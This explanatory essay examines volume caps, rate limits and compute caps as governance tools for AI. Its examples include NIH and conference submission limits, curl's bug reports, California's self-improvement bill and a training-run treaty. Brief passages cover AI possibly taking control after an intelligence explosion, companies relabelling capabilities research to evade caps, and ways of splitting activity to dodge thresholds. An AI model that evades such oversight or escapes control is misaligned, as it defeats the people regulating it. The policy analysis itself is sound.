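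They also suggest exempting some models from the rules later, for example if a model has not materially contributed to a particular risk after months of use. This would work for harms that are frequent enough to notice, such as bad medical advice, but much less well for rare catastrophes. A few months without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, just as a short test without failures is.

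## Limits on the volume of output and requests

Thresholds based on users or revenue single out large companies, but one person with a chatbot can now produce more text than an office can read. Organisations that have to read this text have started to limit how much each person may send. Most of these limits set a maximum rather than imposing extra duties on people who exceed a threshold.

Premise 3, that officials can measure some quantity that tracks the harm, is easier to satisfy here than for training compute. Every grant application, good or bad, takes up reviewers' time, so the number of applications is close to a direct measure of the burden.

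### Six applications a year

The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, set the clearest cap. NIH (2025) announced a limit of six applications a year from any principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. It had evidence that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 applications in a single round. The cap took effect with the 25 September 2025 deadline and covers new applications, renewals, revisions and second attempts at rejected proposals, but not training or conference grants. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*, an application counts toward the year in which NIH's advisory council is due to review it, which can be the year after the scientist submits it.

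NIH also refuses applications that are "substantially developed by AI". The cap is easier to enforce than this per-act rule because NIH only has to count names, while the rule requires detecting machine-written text, which is unreliable.

The cap stops extreme cases but does little to limit general growth in applications. NIH expects it to affect relatively few investigators. Suppose 30,000 investigators send an average of 1.5 applications a year, and another 100 send ten each. The cap removes 400 applications. If AI tools raise the average for everyone else from 1.5 to 2, NIH receives 15,000 more, and most of those investigators are still well below the limit.

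Amazon's limit on self-published books is much looser. In September 2023 the company cut the number of new titles a user could add to Kindle Direct Publishing to three a day, Publishers Weekly reported. That still allows 1,095 books a year, so it affects only mass producers. Amazon said it wanted to prevent abuse, but also that it had not seen a spike in publishing, according to a statement quoted by the Authors Guild (2023). Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day* adds that Amazon already had a higher limit but would not disclose it. The company told ALLi, an association of independent authors, that it would consider exemptions case by case and that blank journals count as books. There seem to be no public figures on the effects of either Amazon's limit or NIH's.

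### Papers and reviewers

AI conferences rely on volunteers, many of them authors, to review papers. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) runs reviewing for the main conferences on language processing. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that it received 17,087 submissions in May, up 62% from 10,518 in January, while the number of reviewers rose by only 23%. The number of qualified area chairs, who supervise the reviewing, hardly changed, so the average area chair's load rose from about seven papers to twelve. The organisers responded by requiring authors to do more reviewing.

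Other conferences cap the number of papers that can list the same author. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists limits for 2025 that range from 7 papers at the data-mining conference KDD to 25 at the computer-vision conference CVPR. IJCAI set its limit at 10 in 2018, cut it to 6 in 2020 and raised it to 8 in 2021. Organisers apparently have no firm way to work out the right number.

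The machine-learning conference ICLR has two quotas for 2027. A person may be an author of at most 20 papers, and at most one of those may have no eligible reviewer among its authors. Eligible reviewers must have published in a major machine-learning conference or journal. According to ICLR's explanation of the policy, about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers rejected a quarter of those without full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. Many of these submissions were clearly poor or machine-written, but many others were excellent. The second quota is more interesting because it limits only papers that need reviewing but don't supply an eligible reviewer.

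The preprint server arXiv lets researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal. Under the practice announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer science section accepts review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. 404 Media reports that arXiv blamed a flood of papers, made worse by generative AI, and described the change as stricter enforcement of old rules. The rule applies to each paper rather than capping the total, so a researcher can post 50 review articles if each has been accepted. It also moves the work of checking to journals and conferences, which are short of reviewers too.

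### The curl project's bug bounty

A small team maintains curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. The project used to pay a reward, or "bug bounty", for reports of security flaws. During 2025, AI tools made it easy to send long, convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, first tried to filter reports by how people had produced them. According to LWN, a form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Reporters he banned could open a new account the next day. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

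Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes how the junk reports then stopped being a problem. By April, about 15% to 16% of reports identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before the flood. But ending the payments probably wasn't the main cause. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and more than twenty other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

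The number of reports did not fall either. They were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when the rate was already more than double that of earlier years. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the reports were now typically accurate and that every one of the hundreds received in recent months had involved AI. Accurate reports make the problem harder, since the team can throw away a false report but has to fix a real flaw. They are also good evidence for premise 1, that some harms depend on the total. Most of the reports are accurate, yet together they have pushed the maintainers to the limit of what they can handle, so stricter screening for false reports would not help much.

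In July 2026 the team had tried the strictest possible cap, accepting no vulnerability reports for a month. Maintainers went back to reviewing new features and taking holidays, according to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026). They feared a flood of reports on reopening, but only seven arrived in the first week, one of which was a confirmed flaw of low severity (Stenberg, *Daniel's week* for 8 August 2026). The pause therefore seems to have prevented some reports instead of just delaying them. It is harder to tell whether it also left users exposed, because attackers can use the same tools to find unreported flaws.

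The relief had ended by late October, when about ten reports were arriving each day, and the project changed its procedure again. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that people must now report flaws of low or medium severity publicly, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of reports in recent years fell below high severity. The change spreads the work over more people, though it does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. Stenberg also plans to reject more reports of flaws that harm no users, because many new reports depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use.

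The project also capped pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. *Daniel's week* for 24 October (Stenberg, 2026) reports that each contributor may now have only two open at once, with or without AI. Unlike a limit of six applications a year, this cap adjusts to the maintainers' speed, so nobody has to predict their capacity or revise the number when their capacity changes. A contributor can send about 20 requests a month if maintainers take three days to deal with each one, but only six if they take ten days.

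The computer scientist Donald Knuth has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years. Knuth (2026), in *Moratorium*, blames language models for a flood of reports that arrive faster than he can read them. He will not look at reports sent after 25 November until he has published an updated list of known errors for the relevant book. Random sampling showed that most of the recent reports repeated errors other readers had already found, so a public list should prevent much of the duplication. A limit of one report per reader would not, because a thousand readers could still each report the same error.

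### Mass production without a number

Google's spam policies for web search prohibit "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. They set no cap on how many pages a site may publish. The prohibition applies whether the pages are made by hand or with AI, and using AI is not in itself a violation. Creating several sites to hide the scale also counts as abuse.

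Like the CAN-SPAM email offence, this rule combines volume with wrongdoing, but it uses the word "many" instead of a specific number. A dictionary with 200,000 helpful pages complies, while a site with 500 machine-written reviews of products nobody has tried probably doesn't. A numerical cap low enough to stop the review site would also stop the dictionary.

The policy's disadvantage is that it requires judging the purpose and value of content. Google uses automated systems for this, along with human reviewers when needed, and can lower a site's ranking or remove it from the results. NIH would gain much less from such a rule, because judging whether an application is worth reading is the work it is trying to reduce. Publishers also cannot know exactly what Google will penalize, which makes the policy harder to evade but might deter some useful large sites.

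### How a token bucket works

Websites and AI services commonly limit requests with a method called a token bucket. Here a token is permission to make one request, not a piece of text. For example, each user might have a bucket that holds at most 100 tokens. Every request removes one token, and the service adds ten a minute until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the service refuses or delays further requests.

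A user who starts with a full bucket can send 100 requests at once and then ten a minute. If B is the size of the bucket and r the number of tokens added per minute, the most that anyone can send in t minutes is

B + r × t

A user who starts with 100 requests and gains 10 more each minute can make 100 + 10 × 60 = 700 requests in the first hour. If the user continues at full speed, the second hour allows only 600, because the user has already spent the initial 100.

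A simple limit of 600 requests per clock hour would let someone send 600 at 1:59 and another 600 at 2:00. The bucket is better because it allows at most 120 in any two minutes. The calendar-month total for large traders has the same weakness as the clock-hour limit.

A service that limits each user also needs a limit on total requests, because 1,000 users with full buckets can send 100,000 requests at once. It may also need to account for the length of requests. Summarising a book takes far more computation than correcting a sentence, but each uses one token from the bucket.

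The table shows how long the limit would delay different kinds of misuse from one account, if each email, attempt or answer takes one request.

| Misuse | Requests | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| Getting one dangerous answer | 1 | No delay |
| Trying 500 ways into a server | 500 | 40 minutes |
| Writing 10,000 individual scam emails | 10,000 | 16.5 hours |
| Collecting a million answers to train a copycat model | 1,000,000 | 69 days |

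A rate limit works best against overload and misuse that needs a large volume. It slows the scam emails, giving the service time to notice them, and makes copying a model from a single account impractical. The section after next covers the use of many accounts. A rate limit barely hinders the hacker, who could make 500 attempts in about an hour, and it does nothing about a single dangerous answer. Even if a carefully worded request for a weapon recipe succeeds only one time in five, the attacker will probably get an answer from the first 100 tokens. Suspending an account after a few such requests would be more useful, but that requires recognising what the requests are about, not just counting them.

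No law appears to require AI services to limit the rate of requests. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce that risk, and a developer could do so partly through rate limits, but the Act does not set any. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, comes a little closer. It requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, though the users may continue.

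Companies already have good reasons to limit requests, since overload costs them money and annoys other customers. They have less reason to limit them when the harm falls on outsiders, such as people who receive scam emails. A legal requirement would be most useful in those cases, but it would have to allow for legitimate bulk uses, such as a hospital sending 50,000 appointment reminders.

### Who bears the cost of a cap

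A flat cap treats careful and careless people alike. Under the NIH limit of six, a scientist with eight well-prepared proposals has to drop two, while a colleague with six hasty ones can submit them all. NIH also counts resubmissions, so a scientist who improves a rejected proposal as the reviewers suggested and submits it again uses up another of the six.

Caps on submissions per author can hurt people who are well within them. Cao and colleagues define an ideal outcome as one where authors over the limit lose exactly their excess papers and nobody else loses any. They prove that this outcome is always possible with two authors but can be impossible with three or more. Suppose a professor submits 26 papers to a conference with a limit of 25, each written with a different student who has no other submission. Whichever paper the organisers reject, a student loses their only submission, while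 the professor loses one of 26.

They propose choosing which papers to reject by the share of each author's work that would be lost. If the professor had written one of the 26 papers alone, the organisers would reject that one and spare all the students. ICLR rejects excess papers at random, so with a limit of 25, each student's paper would still have a one in 26 chance of being rejected. But ICLR flags the excess when authors register their abstracts, which gives the professor time to withdraw a paper.

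A fee lets people decide for themselves which submissions are worth making, the same advantage that a charge per trip had over a cap on driving. IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) introduced a charge of $100 per paper for the 2026 conference and reserved the proceeds for supporting reviewers. If an author values acceptance at $2,000, submitting a hasty paper with an estimated 2% chance of acceptance is worth only $40, which is less than the fee. Submitting a careful paper with a 25% chance is worth $500. The organisers don't need to judge either paper in advance.

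The $100 fee probably doesn't cover the cost of reviewing a paper. If three reviewers spend four hours each, it comes to about $8 an hour. A higher fee would deter more weak papers, but also good papers from researchers without much money. The conference protects some of these researchers by waiving the fee when none of a paper's authors appears on any other submission. But as the rule is written, a researcher who would pay nothing for one paper would owe $200 for two, because neither would qualify for the waiver. A student also loses the waiver if their supervisor and co-author has submitted another paper.

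A deposit charges people only if their submission turns out to be bad, but "bad" is hard to define. If curl asked for $50 and returned it only for confirmed vulnerabilities, then at April's confirmation rate submitters would lose the deposit on about 85% of reports, including many that described an ordinary bug. Returning it for every honest report would be fairer, and would still deter someone who sends hundreds of invented ones. But maintainers would have to read each report to decide, so a deposit saves them work only if it stops people from sending reports.

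A cap can also vary with a contributor's reputation. A new contributor might be limited to two open pull requests and allowed more after submitting ten good ones. This rewards care, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage, as ICLR's second quota does, and it works only if people keep the same identity. NIH knows who its applicants are, but a curl reporter with a bad reputation can switch to a new account.

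These methods all reduce what comes in, but organisations can also increase how much they can read. ICML, another machine-learning conference, gives free registration to the best 25% of its reviewers and may reject all the papers of a reviewer who neglects their duties. It also permits some use of language models in reviewing if a paper's authors agree. If software could reliably do most of the checking, the caps set in 2025 and 2026 would be too low.

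### Campaign spending and loudspeakers

In the United States, a law that limited how much machine-written text people could publish would face a First Amendment objection. The amendment restricts only the government, so private organisations such as Amazon, Google, curl and most conferences can set whatever caps they like. NIH is part of the government, but its cap limits funding applications and leaves scientists free to publish their ideas.

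The main precedent against limits on quantity is Buckley v. Valeo, a 1976 Supreme Court decision. Congress had barred people from independently spending more than $1,000 a year to support or oppose a federal candidate. The Court struck down the limit because it reduced the quantity of speech, including how many issues people could discuss and how large an audience they could reach. The Court compared the limit to letting someone drive as far and as often as they want on a single tank of petrol.

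A later case, McCutcheon v. FEC (2014), bears even more directly on the choice between per-act and aggregate rules. Federal law let a donor give $2,600 to each candidate per election, but no more than $48,600 to all federal candidates over two years. Nobody challenged the first limit, and the Court struck down the second. The 5–4 majority reasoned that if a $2,600 donation does not corrupt one candidate, giving the same amount to many others does not make it corrupting. The majority thus rejected premise 1 for this harm. The dissenters thought large totals could buy influence over a party as a whole.

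Kovacs v. Cooper (1949) supports some limits. The Court upheld a Trenton, New Jersey, ban on trucks that broadcast "loud and raucous" sound in the city's streets. According to the lead opinion, a person at home cannot escape a loudspeaker the way a pedestrian can refuse a leaflet, and speakers had other ways to reach people. In Buckley, the Court distinguished this case because Trenton had regulated how people used sound trucks, while Congress had restricted how much people could communicate by almost any means. This distinction is close to the one economists draw between care and activity level.

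Neither case fits every kind of machine-written speech. A law that allowed each person only ten AI-written political posts a day on their own website would be much closer to Buckley, because it would reduce the amount of political speech and readers could avoid the site. A limit on unsolicited AI-written text messages is closer to Kovacs, because it protects people who never chose to listen. A limit on the comments one person may file with a government agency is not much like either. In a 1984 case about Minnesota's community colleges, the Court held that the public has no constitutional right to make officials listen to its views on policy, which gives the agency some room to limit what it reads.

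The government might argue that machine-written text is not protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The government's argument is weaker when a person tells a model what to argue and publishes the result under their own name, because the person is using the model much as they might use a hired writer.

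Justice Black's dissent in Kovacs also applies to AI. He pointed out that rich speakers could own newspapers and radio stations, while poorer ones relied on cheap methods such as sound trucks. Similarly, a campaign with a large staff could write 10,000 letters by hand, so a cap on only AI-written letters would mainly restrict its poorer opponents. If the worry is that one person is posing as 10,000 citizens, a ban on impersonation would address it more directly and apply from the first false letter.

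A legal rate limit on AI services would be easier to defend than a cap on publication if it were high and applied regardless of what people were writing about. Someone limited to 700 requests an hour could still produce more text than anyone would want to read, so a court might accept the limit as a rule about how people use a shared service. The court would probably treat a limit of ten requests a day like the $1,000 spending limit.

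## Caps on the compute a developer may use

Europe's AI Act and the American state laws let a developer use unlimited compute but impose extra duties above a threshold. Some proposals would limit the total. Many aim at "pacing", which Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines as intervening to delay when AI reaches a given level of ability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what that would mean in practice. The most detailed proposals would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into improving AI, the size of a training run, or the number of chips sold.

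### Reallocating a company's compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies shift some of their compute from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. Most of the proposal covers how a company would measure the share of compute going to each use and how outsiders would check those measurements.

The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), who ran the job and the type of chip. The entry for a customer's request also records whether the company later trains on the conversation. The entry for a research job lists any other jobs that job started, so an auditor can trace a chain of automated experiments.

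The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Work counts as "capabilities" if it improves models' abilities at all, even if it also makes them safer. Capabilities work includes training, generating data, testing new algorithms and using models internally to help with any of these.

Next, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capabilities. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move it to a document that carries real liability for false statements, such as the company's financial disclosures.

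Their example compares a company's disclosure before and after it reallocates its compute.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 66% consists of 64% for research and development and 2% for customer use that the company later trains on.

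The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) roughly estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, by a year. It says a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking control, so governments should use the time to set up something more durable. It also says that its individual details are not very certain.

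Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think additional measures could keep the error around 6% even under significant pressure. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports using 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs disclosures like these, including limits that don't mention compute. For example, if a law required companies to wait before using a new model internally, a company could break it by running the model on chips that nobody monitors. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a complete pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. Nobody would then have to separate permitted from forbidden research, though someone would still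 have to check that companies were not using the inference to generate training data.

Another dispute is over where extra compute for safety should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who limits both the services customers lose and the delay to any new capability. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance to 51%. A starting chance of 25% falls to 14%. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point. But this is only weak evidence against Dean and Larsen's cap, because the model assumes a limit on delay, and delay is what they hope to gain.

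### California's proposed caps

California's November report on AI safety recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement. The Governor of California describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input", and gives no number or metric for the cap. If that definition is taken literally, a company could easily escape it by having an engineer approve each step.

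California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), leading developers would report every month how much compute they use for safety and how much for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. These rules closely resemble Dean and Larsen's plan, but the bill would also cap the share of compute devoted to recursive self-improvement and make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

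California's cap appears narrower than Dean and Larsen's, which covers all capabilities research, whether people or AI systems direct it. A company near California's limit could stay under it by putting people back in charge of some experiments. That might slow the company down, which is one purpose of the cap, but it could also lead to disputes about who was really in charge.

A second article, The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes the limits as conditional. The office could impose them only after findings that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. It could then also require developers to devote a percentage of their compute to reducing risks. Unlike a standing cap, which would apply from the first day, a conditional cap might come too late if officials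 take months to establish that progress is dangerously fast.

Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them. Ranking companies avoids a compute threshold that goes out of date, but the sixth-fastest lab would have no limit, however capable its models were. The cap might let that lab overtake the fifth, so the state would have to keep revising the list.

CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls the limits "speed limits". Another senator, Jerry McNerney, instead wants a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office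 in January.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that take a different approach. They would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep a cap on compute even if one of them passed.

### When total compute doubles

A cap on the share of compute and a cap on the amount can allow the same use at first and different use later. Suppose a company has one million chips and uses 66% of them to improve capabilities. A regulator wants to cut that to 150,000 chips, and can write the limit either as 15% of the company's chips or as a fixed number. The table shows how many chips the company could use for capabilities under each limit.

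| Cap | Company has 1 million chips | Company has 2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of the total | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| Fixed at 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |

When the company doubles its number of chips, the share cap lets it do twice as much capabilities research, while the fixed cap holds that research to 7.5% of its chips. Under the share cap, the company can again use its original 660,000 chips for capabilities research once it owns 4.4 million in total. If its total doubles every year, that takes just over two years. A share cap therefore delays the growth of capabilities research but doesn't stop it, unless officials keep lowering the percentage.

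The share cap also rewards buying chips, since every 85 extra chips for customers allow 15 more for research. Customers would benefit, but because Dean and Larsen's example counts idle chips in the total, a company could also raise its research allowance by buying old chips and leaving them switched off. Converting all chips to H100-equivalents would limit this, and excluding idle chips would prevent it.

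A fixed cap has the opposite weakness. Under a cap of 150,000 chips, a rival with 100,000 could use all of them on capabilities, whereas a 15% cap would limit it to 15,000. Fixed caps therefore favour small companies, which may be desirable if only the largest can build dangerous models.

### A treaty limit on training runs

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international agreement, drafted in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, that would prohibit any training run above a set amount of compute. To enforce the limit, states would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and verify one another's compliance. They would also restrict research that made the limit less effective, such as work on more efficient training.

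This absolute cap applies to each run, not to a developer's yearly total. A developer that doubled its chips could do twice as many runs of the largest permitted size, but no larger ones. People could keep using existing models.

Barnett argues that limiting training is much easier than limiting use, because a finished model runs on only a few chips. Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because a government might not be able to convince others that it had destroyed every copy. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. The treaty would therefore have to take effect before anyone trained such a model, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

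### Chips sold abroad

Governments can also cap the supply of chips. A small number of factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips, so Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. A limit on sales also makes attribution fairly simple, since the manufacturer knows how many chips it has shipped.

A US export rule from January 2026 ties sales of certain chips to China to the volume sold in the United States. This makes the limit relative, like a share cap. Suppose a rule allows one exported chip for every two sold domestically. If domestic sales rise from one million to two million, permitted exports rise from 500,000 to one million, even if the danger of exporting the chips has not changed.

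Such a ratio can protect domestic buyers from shortages, but it may not preserve a country's lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at nine to one. If the United States started with nine units and bought nine more, while China started with one and bought the 4.5 that a one-to-two ratio would permit, the advantage would fall to 18 against 5.5, or about 3.3 to one. The lead would shrink more slowly under a real rule that covered only some chips, and faster if chips were smuggled.

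### Relabelled work

A cap on capabilities research gives companies a reason to label it as something else. A project that trains a model to find flaws in software might count as safety research, product development or work to improve hacking ability. Relabelling matters more when the cap is lower. If a company at the 15% limit uses another 5% of its compute to improve capabilities but classes it as safety research, it exceeds the limit by a third.

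Dean and Larsen worry most about this and about research that is run on outside compute and never logged by the company. Both can happen without anyone deciding to lie, because staff under pressure to meet a target tend to interpret unclear cases in their own favour. As a partial remedy, Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither, which would make a later denial harder.

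The main reply is to define capabilities so broadly that developers can rarely avoid the cap by relabeling their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some work, so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety and the public keeps access to models. But they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than leave capabilities research uncapped. If the exemptions prove too hard to judge, they suggest removing those for narrow safety work, narrow product development, or both.

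Random checks also help. Suppose a company reports 11% of its compute as non-capabilities research, and five of those percentage points are mislabelled. An auditor who samples 30 of the projects in that category, in proportion to their compute, will almost certainly pick at least one mislabelled project. If only half a percentage point is mislabelled, the chance is still about 75%. The auditor must then recognise that the project is mislabelled, which is harder than finding it.

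### Better algorithms

Even if regulators counted every operation perfectly, developers could still get more from each one over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model currently takes 100 times as much compute as a treaty allows. A developer could train it legally after about four years at the slow end of that range, or about 13 months at the fast end. Governments would therefore have to lower the limit repeatedly.

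Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of greater compute efficiency in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. More developers can train a model of a given performance, and those who could already do so can train a better one. A fixed limit on the compute used in training runs would not stop either effect.

In reply, Barnett proposes restricting the research as well, which he thinks is necessary to restrain progress for more than a few months. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview them regularly. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and the interviews would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

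Dean and Larsen's cap addresses improvements in algorithms better than a limit on training runs does, because it includes the compute used for experiments. A company held to 15% can run fewer tests of new methods, so its algorithms should improve more slowly. But the cap cannot stop a researcher from having a good idea that needs little testing, or a company from adopting a method someone else has published.

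### Rivals outside the rule

A cap that binds only some developers may let others catch up. Parrack replies that pacing could slow the United States little, if at all, overall, because its real advantage over China is its compute, not a few months of research. More compute means more AI researchers and experiments running in parallel, and more AI workers across the economy. On this view, the United States can slow down for a while and still have the resources to speed up again.

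Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute when American companies can't. Arithmetic suggests that this objection is serious. Suppose five American labs split nine units of compute equally, giving each 1.8, and China has one unit in a single project. If everyone spends 66% on capabilities, each American lab uses about 1.2 units and China uses 0.66. If the American labs are capped at 15%, each uses only 0.27. Together they still use twice as much as China, but that helps only if they share their results, which competing companies normally don't.

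The reply also depends on export controls, since the nine-to-one ratio would shrink if China could buy or smuggle enough chips. An international agreement would deal with foreign rivals more directly, and Barnett thinks sustained restraint of almost any kind requires one. But governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips, and may refuse to let inspectors into the military data centres where a secret training run would be easiest to hide.

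## Splitting activity to stay under a threshold

Most people who want to avoid a threshold can divide the activity among several accounts, companies or models so that each part stays below it. This is easier than hiding the activity altogether, as a government would by training a model in a secret data centre. When activity is split, Premise 4, that officials can attribute the total to someone, depends on whether anyone can add the parts back together.

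### When splitting pays

Suppose someone has a volume of activity V, and a rule begins to apply at a threshold T. To avoid the rule, they must divide the activity among enough units, n, that V/n is less than T. A unit might be an email domain, a company or a model. If each unit costs c and obeying the rule would cost K, splitting pays when

(n − 1) × c < K

The left side has n − 1 because anyone carrying on the activity needs one unit anyway. If the rule is a cap, K is the value of the activity they would have to give up.

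A business that sends 50,000 emails a day to Gmail users could stay under the 5,000-email threshold for bulk senders by using 11 domains, since ten would put each one exactly at the threshold. If a domain costs $10 a year, the ten extra ones cost $100. An honest shop could comply with Google's rules by changing some settings, perhaps for $50 in staff time, so it has no reason to split. A spammer would have to let people unsubscribe and keep complaints low, which could destroy a business worth $20,000 a year, while splitting costs only $100. The threshold therefore restrains the honest shop much better than the spammer.

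Splitting a large training run, by contrast, is wasteful. Suppose a developer plans to use 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the European threshold. To stay under the threshold, it could train four models with 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations each. At the rental price used earlier, each costs about $10.5 million. The total is the same $42 million as for the single run, but $31.5 million of it pays for three models the developer doesn't need. If the safety duties would have cost $1 million, splitting wastes more than 30 times what it saves. The developer also doesn't get the model it wanted, because four weaker models can't replace a stronger one.

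A metric therefore leaks when extra units are cheap and the activity works just as well in pieces.

| Metric | Unit | Cost of another unit | What splitting loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Account or domain | Nothing, or a few dollars | Very little |
| Cash deposits | Visit to a bank | Some time | Very little |
| Shares in a company | Friendly shareholder | Finding someone trustworthy | Nothing, if they vote together |
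| Users of a social network | Separate network | High | Users can no longer reach each other |
| Training compute | Separately trained model | Millions of dollars | Most of the benefit of a large run |

Barnett warns that developers may learn to spread one training run over several smaller sites. This would make compute harder to add up if officials monitored only large computing clusters.

### Adding up by common control

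The law can add together everything one person controls, as it does for large traders. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Under the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count together, and money deposited over a weekend counts toward the next business day.

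*Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury office that oversees these reports, describes someone who deposits $5,000 in cash into their own account and, later that day, $6,000 in cash into their employer's. A bank that knows this must file a report because one person made both deposits, even though the money has two owners.

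Companies are harder to deal with because the guidance presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can decide otherwise if, for instance, they share staff and premises or pay each other's bills. If two companies linked in this way deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, the bank reports $11,000. But an owner whose three companies operate separately could deposit $9,000 a day for each, or $27,000 in all, without a report. Adding together the deposits of all companies with the same owner would close this gap, but it would also produce many reports about people who just own unrelated businesses, such as a bakery and a launderette.

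The test also depends on what the bank knows. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation* describes a customer who gave cash to two agents of a money-transfer business on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the business knew about both and could add them up. If the customer had used two unconnected businesses, neither would have known the total. Archegos's banks had the same problem on a much larger scale.

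### Adding up by common purpose

Several people can also carry out one plan without any of them controlling the others. Securities law deals with this by treating shareholders who act as a group as one owner. Email providers have to do something similar with much less information.

Some spammers spread their mail over hundreds of unrelated domains, so that each sends very little. Anti-spam groups call this snowshoe spam, because a snowshoe spreads its wearer's weight. The tactic does little to avoid criminal liability, because the law's thresholds apply to everything a person sends. But Google counts mail by domain and may not know that the domains belong together. A provider can instead look for signs that the domains share a purpose, such as identical wording or links to the same shop.

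Similar messages don't prove a common plan. If a charity asks 10,000 supporters to send the same letter to their representatives, a filter could mistake them for one sender. Filters are also becoming more likely to mistake one spammer for many senders, because a language model can word each email differently for a fraction of a cent.

Merger law shows what can happen when officials see each part of an activity but nobody has to report the whole. In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust agencies before large mergers, and in 2001 Congress raised the main threshold for notification to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), by the economist Thomas Wollmann, compares mergers before and after the change. Investigations of newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while the number of these mergers that were between competitors rose. Mergers that still required notification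 showed no similar change, so a general merger boom is unlikely to explain the increase.

Wollmann's study is good evidence that companies respond to a notification threshold, but it doesn't show that they divided large deals into small ones. They may instead have bought more small competitors, which can affect customers in much the same way. A chain that buys ten local clinics from ten different owners for $40 million each spends $400 million without filing a notification, because the rules add together purchases from the same seller but not from unrelated ones. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the American agencies may examine a whole series of acquisitions. That is a common-purpose test, but without notifications the agencies may learn of the series only after the chain dominates the local market.

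### Punishing the intent to split

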